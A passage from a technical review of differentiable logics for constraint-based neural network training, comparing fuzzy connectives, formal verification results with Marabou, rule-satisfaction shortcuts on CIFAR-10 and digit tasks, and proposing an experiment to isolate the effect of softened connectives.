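The exact minimum never falls far behind the other fuzzy conjunctions. In 2024, Flinkow and colleagues concluded that shadow-lifting mattered less than having strong derivatives. DL2's lead on the drone task is also weak evidence about conjunction, because DL2 scores comparisons differently. The drone percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so a lead of 12.5 points probably amounts to eight test cases. None of the security figures come from formal verification. In the 2024 study, each attack used the loss of the logic it was testing, so those figures may be too high for the same reason as DL2's 99.8%.

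The 2024 study also included one verification experiment on MNIST, which required the logit of the true class to stay at 3 or above when every pixel could change by up to 0.4. The network trained with DL2 had a security of 100%, but the verifier Marabou proved the property for only 73 of the 356 pictures it finished checking, or 20.5%. Counting timeouts, as the 2026 paper does, lowers this to 14.6% of all 500 pictures. For the network trained with fuzzy logic, Marabou proved the property for only 27 pictures.

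For changes of up to 0.2, however, the same DL2 network had proofs for 384 of 500 pictures. The 2026 results follow the same pattern. With DL2, halving the allowed change on the clothing specification raised the share with a proof from 31% to 86%. An engineer who needs proofs for a given cube may therefore benefit from training on a larger one.

A useless network can also have a high satisfaction rate. The 2024 study trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with rules such as "if the picture is probably a cat, dog must be more likely than frog". With Łukasiewicz connectives, security reached 97.1%, but accuracy fell from 62.8% to 18.7%. The networks satisfied the rules by giving "cat" a low probability, even on pictures of cats.

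*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) independently reports a similar shortcut. A rule about rotated digits was supposed to help networks learn digits that were missing from their training data. With one logic-based loss, the network satisfied the rule on every picture by moving probability away from the nine and spreading it over the other digits, but it never learned the digit that the rule was meant to teach. Any report of how often a network satisfies a rule should therefore also give its accuracy on the intended task.

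The verified comparisons of logics described here all come from one group and its collaborators. Affeldt and colleagues, some of whom work with that group, wrote in February 2026 that it was still unclear which differentiable logic works best for training.

### An experiment that would isolate softness

The experiment must change only the connective. The clothing specification is a good starting point because it compares logits with each other and has no comparison that always holds.

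1. Use plain, unbounded margins throughout, and train with exact minimum and maximum and with log-sum-exp at p = 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. If the software works correctly, the results at p = 100 should be close to the exact ones.
2. Give every version the same starting weights, order of pictures and gradient balance. Record the typical gap between margins as well, because a hardness means little without it.
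3. Choose the connective for the worst-picture search separately from the one for the weight update. The four combinations of exact and soft would show whether softness helps to find violations or to repair them.
4. Add versions that cut the loss off at 0, again separately for the search and the update, to measure the effect of flat regions.
5. Include ordinary adversarial training as a control.
6. Attack each comparison separately, then verify with a time limit long enough to settle most cases. Report proofs, violations and undecided cases separately, along with accuracy.

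Five seeds per setting would be too few, because some settings in the 2026 experiments varied by about 12 percentage points between runs. At that spread, detecting a ten-point difference four times out of five takes about 23 runs per setting. Sharing the starting weights between versions might reduce this number.

Softening should matter most for "or", so a second specification should contain an "or" that the network cannot satisfy trivially, such as "exactly one" for the dice. The dice set would need many more photographs, because each of the 68 test photographs counts for 1.5 percentage points.
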